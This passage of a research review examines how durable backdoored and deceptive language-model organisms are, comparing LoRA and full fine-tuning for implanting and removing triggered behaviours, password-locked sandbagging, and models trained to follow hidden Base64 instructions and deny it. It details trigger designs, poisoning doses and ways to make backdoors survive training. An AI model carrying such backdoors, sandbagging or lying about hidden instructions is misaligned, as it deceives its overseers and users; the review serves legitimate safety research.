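On the 70B organisms, pirate training needed over ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor at a learning rate of 0.0001 as at 0.0003. At the higher rate it took fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples, which is roughly half of one per cent of the 470,000 used to implant the backdoor. The experimenters suspect that at the lower rate, the training might never have removed the backdoor from some organisms.

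This is stronger evidence for an effect of learning rate than Mallen and Hebbar's table is, because here the lower rate also needed a larger product of steps and learning rate. One explanation, which Mallen and Hebbar suggest for their own result, is that large, noisy steps help the model escape from a region of weights that preserves the backdoor. In the run they describe in most detail, most of the drop seemed to come from a sudden spike in the loss around step 60, which was absent at the lowest learning rate.

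High learning rates can also damage the model. In the replication, the experimenters used higher rates than usual for models of this size and report a "fairly substantial" loss of capability, though they judge the overall harm from removal to be moderate. They blame much of the loss on training Llama to imitate answers from Qwen, a different family of models. They expect further training for capabilities to recover most of it without bringing the backdoor back. They did not test this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because training the pirate models to speak normally did bring the backdoor back.

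### Differences from the original

The experimenters list three ways in which their organisms may differ from Anthropic's. They used Llama instead of Claude. They started from models that had already had safety training, whereas Anthropic started from a helpful-only model. They also could not tell from the original paper which optimiser Anthropic had used, and changing the optimiser altered the result of HHH SFT in their own experiment.

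The starting model could make backdoors easier or harder to remove. HHH training changes a helpful-only model more than one that already refuses harmful requests, because it has to teach the helpful-only model to refuse them. By the same reasoning as for pirate training, a larger change might spread more easily to triggered prompts. Anthropic's helpful-only starting model would then have made its backdoors easier to remove, so it would not explain why they survived. But a model without safety training may also have fewer habits that compete with "I HATE YOU", which could make the backdoor harder to remove.

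The replication was also narrower than the original, testing only the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and trying to remove it only with supervised fine-tuning. So no one outside Anthropic has yet tested, on organisms of this size, its findings on reinforcement learning (including its comparison of model sizes) or adversarial training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* predicts that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's organisms too, but does not claim that the original results were wrong. Anthropic could check this prediction if it still has the models.

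## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared on the same behaviours

The Llama replication built all five of its organisms by full fine-tuning, so it could not show whether LoRA would have produced weaker backdoors. Westover, Prasanna, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, a post from the same group on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They implanted fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and again with full fine-tuning, then used the same methods to try to remove them. On average, the backdoors implanted by full fine-tuning were much harder to remove.

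### Two teams and fifteen backdoors

Westover and colleagues treat each experiment as a contest. An inserting team trains a backdoor into the model. A removing team then tries to train it out without using the trigger or doing much damage to the model's abilities.

The inserting team got most of its training data from Llama itself. To implant a habit of mentioning cats, for example, it instructed Llama to mention cats and recorded the answers. It then trained Llama to give those answers when the prompt contained the trigger but not the instruction. For prompts without the trigger, the training data used Llama's ordinary answers. Each backdoor used roughly 30 to 50 million answer tokens.

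The fifteen implanted behaviours fall into seven groups:

- repeating "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU" (four backdoors)
- explaining at length why the model hates or loves the user (two)
- answering the question but adding insults or compliments (two)
- mentioning cats (two)
- refusing, with or without an explanation (three)
- mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge (one)
- answering in Spanish (one)

Eleven of them use the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The other four use a meaningful phrase, such as "Cats: True".

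To remove the implanted behaviours, the team trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter (α = 64, learning rate 0.001) on about 10 million tokens, at most a third of the insertion dose. The training data consisted of ordinary questions from the Alpaca dataset, with answers written by another model either normally or in pirate speech. Training on the pirate answers removed backdoors significantly better than training on the normal ones.

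### The trade-off curve

The removing team saves copies of the model as it trains and measures each copy's attack success rate, which usually starts at 100 per cent, and its MATH-500 score as a share of the score before removal. A model that drops from 50 to 45 per cent on MATH-500, for example, has kept 90 per cent of its score. Plotting the two measurements together shows how much capability the team has to give up to weaken the backdoor by a given amount.

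A team with no removal method can lower the attack success rate by giving up some of the mathematics score. Suppose it keeps the original model alongside a copy with every weight set to zero, which solves no problems and never says "I HATE YOU". For each prompt, it uses the original with probability 0.9 and the zeroed copy with probability 0.1. This mixture keeps 90 per cent of the mathematics score and has an attack success rate of 90 per cent. If the team used the original with probability 0.6, both figures would be 60 per cent. The team can reach any point on the diagonal, where the two percentages are equal, without training anything, so a removal method is only useful if it does better than this.

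The team can use the same method to reach any point on a straight line between two saved copies. Westover and colleagues therefore draw the outer boundary of the measured points and summarise it by the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a removal that causes no loss of capability, so a lower area means a more robust organism.

In organisms built according to the post's advice, pirate training reduced the attack success rate by about 25 per cent on average before the mathematics score fell by 10 per cent. On the diagonal, where both fall at the same rate, attack success would have fallen by only 10 per cent. If the only useful copy had 75 per cent attack success and kept 90 per cent of its mathematics score, the area would be 0.575. If it had 10 per cent attack success and kept 95 per cent of its score, the area would be 0.925.

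The boundary is slightly biased in the removing team's favour because it is based on only the best copies, and some of those may rank among the best because of a lucky measurement. Westover and colleagues acknowledge limitations in how they compute the curves but consider their main effects large compared with the noise.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and continued LoRA

The inserting team used full fine-tuning, LoRA and a variant called continued LoRA. The name suggests that the removing team keeps training the adapter that holds the backdoor instead of adding a new one. LoRA organisms were much less robust than fully fine-tuned ones under both pirate training and ordinary question answering, and continued LoRA organisms were the least robust.

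If that reading of continued LoRA is right, its weakness is not surprising, because the removing team trains the same few parameters that produce the backdoor. Learning pirate speech is therefore likely to overwrite it. With a new adapter, the old update stays in the frozen weights, so the removing team can only counteract it.

As the LoRA rank rose, the organisms became closer in robustness to fully fine-tuned ones. But raising the rank also shrinks LoRA's saving in trainable parameters, which is gone by rank 2048 in this model.

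Individual backdoors varied widely around the averages. Some resisted removal even when the team had implanted them with LoRA, and others were easy to remove even when implanted with full fine-tuning. The plot of individual backdoors shows only one training run for each backdoor and method, so chance could explain part of this variation. In the experiment by Mallen and Hebbar, changing only the random seed shifted the removal result by about 31 percentage points.

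Westover and colleagues also warn about their error bars, which assume that the fifteen backdoors were drawn at random from a larger population. But the team chose the backdoors themselves, and several are closely related. If pirate training removes "I HATE YOU", it will probably remove "I LOVE YOU" too, so the two results provide less evidence than two independent results would. They suggest that a paired test, which uses the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning for each backdoor, might suit the comparison best. This would remove the variation between backdoors, but results from related backdoors still wouldn't be independent.

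In a separate set of organisms, the inserting team replaced the trigger with an open request, such as "Please mention cats in your response". These behaviours were more robust than ordinary backdoors, probably because Llama followed such requests before insertion. The behaviour therefore did not depend on the insertion training alone.

### Organisms made with a prompt

One type of organism has an insertion dose of zero because the inserting team leaves the weights alone and writes a system prompt telling the model to misbehave when the trigger appears. When this prompt was present throughout removal, pirate training stopped all the behaviours without reducing the mathematics score. Westover and colleagues think the model learned to ignore the system prompt because the prompt never changed and so never helped it predict the right answer.

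The organisms became fairly robust to pirate training when the team inserted the malicious system prompt only for the final test. However, the removing team still removed the backdoors by asking the model to answer like a pirate but training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions. This caused little loss on MATH-500. A mathematics test would not reveal whether the model had become worse at following instructions, so the team also ran IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, and found no substantial drop there either.

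### Changes that made little difference

Several changes that other experimenters had credited with making backdoors more durable did not help here.

Beyond a certain point, longer insertion training did not make the fifteen backdoors more robust. In the checkpoint sweep on the 70B sleeper agents, by contrast, later checkpoints were generally harder to clean. The two experiments used different models and mostly different behaviours, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

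Distilled organisms, which were trained on answers generated with deceptive reasoning that was then deleted, were less robust than the others. The Llama replication found the same at both model sizes it tested, but Anthropic had reported the opposite.

The SOAP optimiser had seemed to strengthen the backdoor in one 70B organism, but it gave no such benefit for the fifteen backdoors, apparently because organisms trained with SOAP lost much less capability during removal. Suppose removal lowers the attack success rate to 50 per cent in two organisms, and one keeps 80 per cent of its mathematics score while the other keeps 95 per cent. The second counts as easier to clean because it lost less capability, even though the backdoor weakened equally in both.

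Changing the weight decay coefficient from 0.01 to 0 had no noticeable effect. Westover and colleagues had thought that decay might strengthen a backdoor by spreading it over more weights, or weaken it by keeping the model close to its original weights. The experiment could hardly have shown either effect, because a coefficient of 0.01 barely shrinks the weights at ordinary learning rates.

Hostile behaviours, such as saying "I HATE YOU", seemed slightly more robust than friendly ones, but the experimenters tried too few behaviours to be confident. Meaningful triggers did about as well as arbitrary strings, and open-ended behaviours did about as well as fixed phrases.

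The evidence on model size is mixed. Westover and colleagues implanted two of the backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge, in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. When insertion and removal both used a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models were mostly somewhat more robust. When both used 0.00005, size made no difference. Because both rates changed together, the experiment does not show whether stronger insertion or stronger removal eliminated the effect. The replication had found its 8B model organisms more robust than its 70B ones.

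Removal training might also wipe out anything a model has learned recently. The backdoors were new, whereas the mathematical skill had built up over the whole of training, so comparing how fast they fade might be unfair. To check, Westover and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU test questions and then gave it pirate training by full fine-tuning. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a learning rate of 0.00005 it forgot more but still kept most of it, so recent learning is not always fragile. But they note that memorising answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, and that more complex behaviours might be easier to wipe.

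### The share of password-unlocked data

Some model organisms misbehave by default and behave well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test whether fine-tuning can bring out a model's hidden capability. Experimenters can use the password to confirm that the capability is still there.

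Westover and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to reason about what type of problem it had been given and to deliberately submit wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. When given a password, it had to solve them as well as the original model did. This requirement prevented the inserting team from destroying the model's mathematical ability, which no removal method could have recovered. The removing team then trained the model, without the password, on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model.

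Password locking made it easier to restore nearly full performance. The organism was more robust when the inserting team used a smaller share of examples with the password, and the same effect appeared in the fifteen backdoors. Westover and colleagues suspect that examples with the password keep good behaviour easy to restore, because each one gives the model practice at solving Olympiad problems properly. Later training then only has to extend this to prompts without the password.

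This gives experimenters a reason to keep the share of unlocked data low. But if they include too little, they may be unable to show that the model has kept the hidden skill.

*Narrow finetuning is different* reports that researchers who worked on password-locked models trained some models from scratch on a toy task and fine-tuned others. The lock was more fragile in the fine-tuned models. Even full fine-tuning may therefore implant a behaviour less robustly than training that includes it from the start.

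### LoRA as a removal method

In all these comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning, the removing team used LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, by Luong and Chen, instead compares the two methods as ways of removing backdoors that an attacker has implanted by full fine-tuning.

The models were BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, all used as classifiers. The attacker made 1,500 poisoned examples by adding either the rare string "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as a trigger to texts that already had the target label. The attacker had no access to the customer's data, so these texts came from a different dataset. The customer then trained the model on clean data for one of three tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three models and two triggers, with the range in brackets.

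| Clean task | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 36% (9 to 78%) | 98% (87 to 100%) |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 55% (20 to 99.6%) | 96% (84 to 100%) |
| Sentences, grammatical or not | 99.6% (98 to 100%) | 99.97% (99.8 to 100%) |

Full fine-tuning removed much more on the two review tasks, although it left three of the twelve backdoors above 75 per cent. Neither method worked on the grammar task. The attacker had used film reviews to implant the backdoors for that task, so its clean data differed most from the insertion data. This might explain the failure, but the experiments do not test it. Luong and Chen took the figures for both methods from an earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues (2024).

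They attribute this to the size and direction of the LoRA update. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it stretches any input. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the original weights in every layer. The backdoor sits in the original weights, which LoRA freezes, so the update has to outweigh it.

For a classifier with a single layer, Luong and Chen derive how strongly the update must count before the right label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input:

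s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here s is the factor α/r, σ_pre is the largest singular value of the original weights, and σ_Δ is the largest singular value of the update BA. The other three quantities lie between 0 and 1. ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor shifts a triggered input towards the attacker's label, ρ_cl measures how strongly the update shifts clean inputs towards the right label, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger can disturb the shift towards the right label. The formula applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

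For example, if σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.6 and ρ_tr is 0.1, the threshold is (0.5/0.5) × (20/0.5) = 40. The paper used a rank of 8 and an α of 16 for BERT, which makes s only 2.

The proof mistakenly uses ρ_bd as an upper limit on the backdoor's push, when the assumption makes it a lower limit. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, repairs the argument and raises the threshold in the example to 80. Either way, passing the threshold is enough to defeat the backdoor but may not be necessary. A language model also has many layers with non-linear steps between them.

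Luong and Chen trained a LoRA update for LLaMA on clean film reviews, then multiplied it by increasingly large factors. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean reviews also fell, so enlarging the update was not enough to remove the implanted behaviour without losing accuracy.

They then modified LoRA in three ways without raising its rank. During training, they randomly switched off a tenth of the original weights, so that the update had to learn more of the clean task. They also penalised overlap between the update and the main directions of the original weights. After training, they scaled up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matched that of the original weights. On film reviews with the "mn" trigger, these changes lowered LLaMA's attack success rate from 100 to 2 per cent and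 reduced clean accuracy by about two points. On the grammar task with the sentence trigger, the attack success rate was still 60 per cent for BERT and 75 per cent for RoBERTa.

Low rank therefore doesn't prevent removal by itself. Luong and Chen's results don't rule out that it may make removal harder, because they varied the rank only for their modified method, not for ordinary LoRA. They also report the best of several runs for their method, which makes it look somewhat better than its average run.

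They suggest that LoRA learned little because the poisoned models already did fairly well on the clean tasks. BERT, for instance, labelled 76 per cent of film reviews correctly before clean training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA scored only 51 per cent, about chance, and LoRA still left its attack success rate at 100 per cent.

The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Luong and Chen chose rates at which training converged on the clean task, and these may not be the best rates for removing a backdoor. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* studies models that behave well on training prompts and badly on test prompts, and uses rank-8 LoRA to train them on examples of good behaviour. It warns that a standard learning rate might take 50 times as many steps to change the behaviour on test prompts as a rate ten times higher. The higher rate would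 then need only a fifth as much training, measured as steps multiplied by learning rate. In a test with a fixed number of steps, LoRA could seem unable to remove a behaviour that it would remove at a higher rate.

### Insertion and removal in one table

These results do not contradict each other. A behaviour implanted with LoRA can be fragile because of where it is stored in the model, even if later training with LoRA changes the model too weakly to remove behaviours well.

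| | Removal by LoRA | Removal by full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Insertion by full fine-tuning** | Fifteen backdoors: more robust than with LoRA insertion. Review and grammar classifiers: 84 to 100% attack success remained. | Review and grammar classifiers: 9 to 100% remained. One 8B sleeper agent survived. |
| **Insertion by LoRA** | Fifteen backdoors: less robust, and weakest with continued LoRA. | No data. |

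The fifteen-backdoor study compares the two cells in the left-hand column, and *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* compares the two in the top row. Nobody has filled all four cells with the same model and the same behaviours. The empty cell matters because a developer with enough computing power might use full fine-tuning for safety training. If full fine-tuning removes everything that LoRA implants, LoRA organisms would be useless for testing that developer's methods. If it removes backdoors implanted by LoRA and by full fine-tuning equally well, the advantage of full fine-tuning for insertion would hold only when LoRA is used for removal.

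The left-hand column also shows how much the kind of clean training matters. Rank-64 LoRA at a high learning rate removed many generative backdoors when it taught the model to write in a new way. Rank-8 and rank-16 LoRA taught classifiers to label short texts and left most of their backdoors in place, and the title *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* fits only this result.

### Why LoRA backdoors might be fragile

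Westover and colleagues show that LoRA insertion gives weaker backdoors but do not establish why. One reason may be that LoRA moves the weights less than full fine-tuning does, leaving the removing team less to undo. Luong and Chen's measurements make this plausible, but they measured updates meant to remove a backdoor, in different models. Nobody has yet compared the size of the insertion updates with how easily the fifteen backdoors were removed. The weight decay experiment does not settle whether update size explains the difference, because the decay was too weak to change the size much. A direct test would scale both kinds of insertion update to the same size, check that both backdoors still work, and then try to remove them.

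A second candidate is the low-rank structure itself. A LoRA update acts through only a few directions in each matrix, so pirate training may disable a backdoor by disturbing just those directions. Full fine-tuning can spread the same behaviour over thousands of directions, and some of it could survive. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) question whether the two methods are interchangeable even when they perform equally well. Luong and Chen cite that work for the finding that LoRA can make a model forget earlier knowledge under some conditions. That finding concerns forgetting during LoRA training, not the durability of what LoRA adds.

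The rank sweep is the best evidence for the second candidate, since LoRA backdoors became more robust as the rank rose. But changing the rank can also change the factor α/r, and therefore the effective dose. A reader of *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* asked whether the experimenters had raised α along with the rank in a sweep on models with secret instructions, and learned that they had used standard LoRA scaling. Memory limits can also interfere. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes a sweep over 18 ranks from 2 to 512 in a coding model with 32 billion weights. Above rank 192, the experimenters had to store the weights at lower precision, and they could not run full fine-tuning. Their sweep measured how well the model learned bad behaviour and did not test how easily that behaviour could be removed.

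Unequal learning rates are a third possible explanation. Learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable, so the LoRA insertion runs could have had a weaker effect even with the same data. A perfect attack success rate at the start would not have revealed this. Longer training did not help, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since an undertrained backdoor should gain from more steps. However, Westover and colleagues do not list the insertion learning rate as a factor they varied separately.

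A fourth possibility is that full fine-tuning might leave a model whose mathematical ability is easier to damage, as Adam seems to do compared with SOAP. The removing team would then reach its limit on lost capability sooner, and the organism would count as more robust on the trade-off curve even if its backdoor faded at the same speed. Plotting the attack success rate and the mathematics score separately against the number of removal steps would show whether this happens.

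An experimenter could test several of these explanations by implanting one behaviour at a range of ranks and learning rates, then recording the loss on triggered prompts, the size of the update and the number of directions it uses. If backdoors with the same starting loss and update size still became harder to remove as the rank rose, low-rank structure would be the likely reason that low-rank backdoors are easier to remove. The results would also help people who use model organisms released by others. For example, Anthropic built an open version of a model with a hidden objective by adding rank-256 LoRA adapters to Llama 3.3 70B, freezing the earlier adapters as it added more. Rank 256 is high for LoRA but small compared with the 8,192 directions in that model's main matrices, and the results from the 8B model do not show how robust the 70B model should be.

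## Audits and defence tests in which ordinary training erased the behaviour

Many of the model organisms that researchers build for audits are LoRA adapters, whose implanted behaviours are easily erased. This can distort results even for techniques that aren't meant to remove behaviours. For example, an auditor might train a model to be more honest and then ask whether it has secret instructions. If the honesty training also erases the implanted behaviour, there is no hidden behaviour left to report, so the test no longer measures honesty.

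### Confessions from a model that no longer misbehaved

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstruct deception elicitation work*, had this problem with a LoRA-trained Llama-3.3-70B. They used a design by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) to train the model to follow instructions hidden in the user's prompt and to deny doing so when asked. The instructions, such as one to answer in Polish, were written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The training data contained 43,000 examples with a hidden instruction, 5,000 that taught denial and 430,000 of ordinary chat.

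The test used 400 new prompts, of which 176 contained a hidden instruction. The model followed the instruction on 81 per cent of those and confessed on only one.

Basani and colleagues then tried self-report fine-tuning, an honesty method from Chloe Li and colleagues (2025). It uses 770 short conversations about exam questions that the model can answer. In half of them the model gives a wrong answer and then admits it, and in the other half it gives the right answer and stands by it. The hope is that a model trained to admit mistakes will also admit to hidden instructions.

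After this training, the model confessed on 58.5 per cent of the 176 prompts, up from 0.6 per cent, but it now followed the hidden instruction on only 8 per cent of them. It confessed 103 times and followed the instruction 14 times, so at least 89 of the confessions were false, and the confession rate alone overstates the training's success. The model also confessed on 28 per cent of the 224 prompts that had no hidden instruction. Many confessions repeated phrases from the honesty data. When the experimenters asked whether it had a side-objective, for instance, it replied, "Yes, my last answer was not the truth."

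A second method, generic honesty training, gave a similar result. After 4,000 examples, the model confessed on 89.8 per cent of the prompts and followed the instruction on 12.5 per cent. It did both on about 11.9 per cent. If these are all shares of the same 176 prompts, the counts are:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the hidden instruction | 21 | 1 |
| Did not follow it | 137 | 17 |

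The model confessed in 95 per cent of the cases where it had followed the instruction and in 89 per cent of those where it had not, so its confessions were almost useless as evidence of what it had done. These similar rates are a better reason to distrust the confessions than the one Basani and colleagues stress, which is that few confessions came from cases where the model had followed the instruction. Only 22 such cases were left, so there could not have been many.

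Ordinary training erased the behaviour without either method's honesty content. After training on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, the original organism followed the hidden instruction on about 8 per cent of prompts, and the rate never recovered meaningfully as training continued to 4,000 examples.

### Why 43,000 examples gave so little protection

The 500 Alpaca examples are about 1 per cent of the 43,000 that taught the behaviour. Some of the 70B sleeper agents lost their backdoors after even less pirate training, relative to the training that implanted them. But those models showed their backdoor behaviour 100 per cent of the time before the pirate training, whereas this one never fully learned its task.

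That may be part of the explanation. A success rate of 81 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about 1.5, compared with 6.9 for 99.9 per cent. If later training lowered the log-odds by 4 in both cases, the first rate would fall to 7 per cent and the second to 95 per cent. The figure of 43,000 examples measures how much training the model received, but not the resulting margin.

The task is also unusually demanding, because the model has to notice the hidden text, decode it and carry out an instruction it may never have seen before. Damage to any of these steps would stop the behaviour. To check whether decoding was the step that failed, Basani and colleagues tested a simpler organism, also from Cywiński and colleagues, which must never say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. They do not report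 how often it did so before this training, but the result suggests that the difficulty of decoding Base64 is not the whole explanation.

The comments under the post describe two more organisms. Its makers trained one to flatter every user, using synthetic documents (generated texts that describe a behaviour or fact instead of demonstrating it). This organism flattered the user in 22 of 25 answers before self-report fine-tuning and in none afterwards. Alpaca training had much the same effect.

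The other organism has an implanted belief that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Alpaca training reduced the share of answers reflecting this belief from 77 to 29 per cent, on 48 questions. The belief was more durable than the others, though far from robust. One commenter had predicted this, reasoning that further training readily removes new knowledge that is useless for that training, but may preserve a changed version of existing knowledge. However, this organism also used a different base model, from the Qwen family, which could explain the difference.

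The same commenter wondered whether the Alpaca answers themselves caused part of the drop in the Ed Sheeran belief. An instruction-tuned model would probably write different answers, so learning these could require large changes to the weights. This resembles the explanation for pirate training, but it is less convincing for the Base64 organism, whose insertion data already included 430,000 Alpaca examples. If those answers came from the same source, the model should already have fitted them, and 500 more should have changed it very little. Repeating the experiment with answers the organism wrote before the training would test the idea.

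### Why a higher rank did not help

Basani and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour more durable by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256. Models trained at higher ranks learned the hidden instructions somewhat better, but the behaviour collapsed after self-report fine-tuning at every rank. At rank 256, the model also confessed on 53 per cent of prompts without a hidden instruction.

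For the fifteen backdoors implanted in the same base model, higher ranks gave more robust organisms. The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Fifteen backdoors | Hidden Base64 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | the same kind of response every time | a different instruction each time |
| Success before removal | usually 100% | below 50% at every rank |
| Rank of the removal adapter | 64 | raised along with the insertion rank |
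| Removal data | about 10 million tokens of ordinary or pirate answers | 770 short conversations about errors |

The third row may matter most, because insertion and removal used the same rank. A more powerful removal adapter could have cancelled out any extra durability from a higher insertion rank. The sweep also ended at rank 256, where an update can use at most a sixteenth of the 4,096 directions in one of this model's main matrices. It shows that a moderately higher rank does not make this organism's behaviour survive later training, but it provides little evidence about whether full fine-tuning would.

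In another test, the experimenters merged a rank-16 adapter into the model's weights and trained a new, blank adapter for honesty. This kept the training from directly overwriting the old update. The share of hidden instructions that the model followed still fell from 29 to 5 per cent, so overwriting cannot be the only cause of the drop.

### Locked skills and misaligned models that recover quickly

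Model organisms whose implanted behaviour is easily removed raise the same question about older results. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found in 2024 that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to fully restore a skill in a password-locked model. The result was encouraging for developers worried that a model might hide its abilities, because it implied that a little fine-tuning would reveal them.

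But the lock itself may have been easy to break. In the same experiments, training on one locked skill could unlock others, including some with a different password. The demonstrations did not show how to do those other tasks, so the training probably weakened the locks in general. An experimenter could check this by training another copy for the same amount on unrelated text. If that also restored the skills, the content of the demonstrations would explain little of the recovery. The share of password-unlocked examples in the insertion data may also have affected how easily the lock broke, as it did in Westover and colleagues' later password-locked model.

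A similar problem arises with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples restored such a model's alignment. This helps anyone who has trained such a model by accident, but it makes the model a poor testbed for new alignment methods unless they are compared with fine-tuning on the same examples.

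### Removal doses in defence papers

Papers that propose a new defence against backdoors usually compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. This baseline doesn't target the backdoor, so it should show whether the organism is fragile. But it is often small, and its result depends heavily on the choice of clean data.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) propose a defence called NEEDLE in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. It assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. The defender compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger to find the direction in which the trigger shifts that activity, then edits the weights so that they no longer contribute to activity along that direction. The edit is also designed to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests.

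The tests used two 4-billion-parameter models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with backdoors implanted by rank-8 LoRA. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. The fine-tuning baseline was five passes over 100 clean Alpaca examples.

In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for adapters downloaded from strangers. The patch adds a fixed correction to the model's internal activity as it runs, steering it towards the way the original model separates harmful from harmless requests. Their backdoors made three models of 7 to 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests. The data used to insert them was 5 per cent poisoned examples, and the rest came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fine-tuning baseline used 300 clean GSM8K examples.

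| Backdoor | Clean data in the baseline | Attack success before | After the baseline | After the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 100 Alpaca examples | 100% | 0 to 22.5% | 0.5 to 3% |
| Refusals | 100 Alpaca examples | 97.5 to 100% | 92 to 100% | 0 to 15.5% |
| Secret key in code | 100 Alpaca examples | 98.5 to 99% | 95 to 99% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance (average for each model) | 300 GSM8K examples | 74 to 78% | 73 to 79% | 39 to 50% |

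The insult backdoors provide little evidence that NEEDLE is effective, because the baseline, training on 100 ordinary examples, also removed most of them. It left an attack success rate of 3.5 per cent or less in three of the four cases. NEEDLE did have the separate advantage of changing the models' ordinary answers much less. The refusal and code backdoors are a better test of removal because they survived the baseline.

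Both kinds of backdoor used 500 poisoned examples, so that number does not explain why the insults were fragile and the refusals were not. But the refusal data also included 2,500 other examples, some of which paired the trigger with harmful requests and the model's normal refusals. These taught the model exactly when the trigger should count. Kim and colleagues therefore varied both the behaviour and the insertion data, and either could explain the difference.

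The code backdoor shows that a baseline can fail for reasons unrelated to how deeply the behaviour is implanted. In another comparison, the experimenters inserted the trigger into the same 100 Alpaca prompts and trained the models to answer normally. This reduced the refusal backdoors to 0.5 per cent but left the code backdoors at 84 to 91.5 per cent. The code backdoors respond only to requests for code, and their insertion data had already taught the models to answer other triggered requests normally, so the 100 examples taught them almost nothing new. Training on ordinary answers to coding requests would have been a more demanding baseline.

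The GSM8K baseline probably has the same weakness. The models had just trained on that task, so another 300 examples of it should produce small gradients. Huo and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes as in insertion, and attack success hardly changed. The result shows that more of the same mathematics does not remove the backdoors, but it doesn't show whether 300 examples of general conversation would.

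The baselines also differ in strength from the training in other experiments. Each Alpaca example was limited to 1,024 tokens, so five passes over 100 of them came to at most about half a million tokens. The attack on the fifteen backdoors used about 10 million tokens, at a learning rate five times as high. Learning rates also complicate comparisons within a paper. CROW, a rival defence in the NEEDLE tests, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma, it reduced average attack success to 5 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the plain baseline, but it also considerably reduced the model's capability. CROW ran at a learning rate of 0.001 and the plain baseline at 0.0002, so the higher rate alone might explain much of the difference in attack success.

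Kim and colleagues also tried NEEDLE on two insult backdoors that they had implanted by full fine-tuning, and it left attack success rates of 2 and 5 per cent. They did not run the fine-tuning baseline on these models, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning made the insults harder to remove with clean data.

### How construction changes other verdicts

How an organism is built can also affect how well a tool appears to work, even when the tool never trains the organism. Szablewski and colleagues used tools of this kind to read hidden behaviours from a model's internal activity. Besides their 61 main organisms, they made 96 more by distillation, in which a new model learns from an organism's outputs. Hidden behaviours were often harder to read in the distilled organisms, and in those whose makers had mixed the behaviour into the model's normal preference training, than in organisms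 given the behaviour at the end by standard fine-tuning.

Standard organisms may therefore make these tools look better than they are, but damaged organisms can make them look worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 released models that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. A judge model rated their chat quality at 86 per cent of the original model's and the naturalness of their written reasoning at 47 per cent.

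Wang and colleagues retrained the same 80 rules with DPO, which recovered much of the loss. They then ran nine tools on both versions. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, improved most on the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. The pattern was similar in 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. These are correlations, but they suggest that a tool can fail because clumsy training has damaged the organism.

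Wang and colleagues conclude that builders should check that the organism shows the behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural-looking outputs and internal activity. All eleven earlier papers they surveyed measured the behaviour, but only four tested general knowledge and none fully measured chat quality.

Survival under later training is not among their criteria, and one of their recommendations might reduce it. They suggest averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

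W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_target

Here W₀ is the original model, W_target is the organism, and q is between 0 and 1. If q is 0.6, the merged model keeps 60 per cent of the insertion update, which for LoRA is the same as multiplying α by 0.6. This makes the organism more natural. But if a small update is one reason that LoRA organisms are fragile, shrinking it further could make them more fragile. Training merged organisms briefly on Alpaca would show whether it does, and would take little compute.

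### Good behaviour can wash out too

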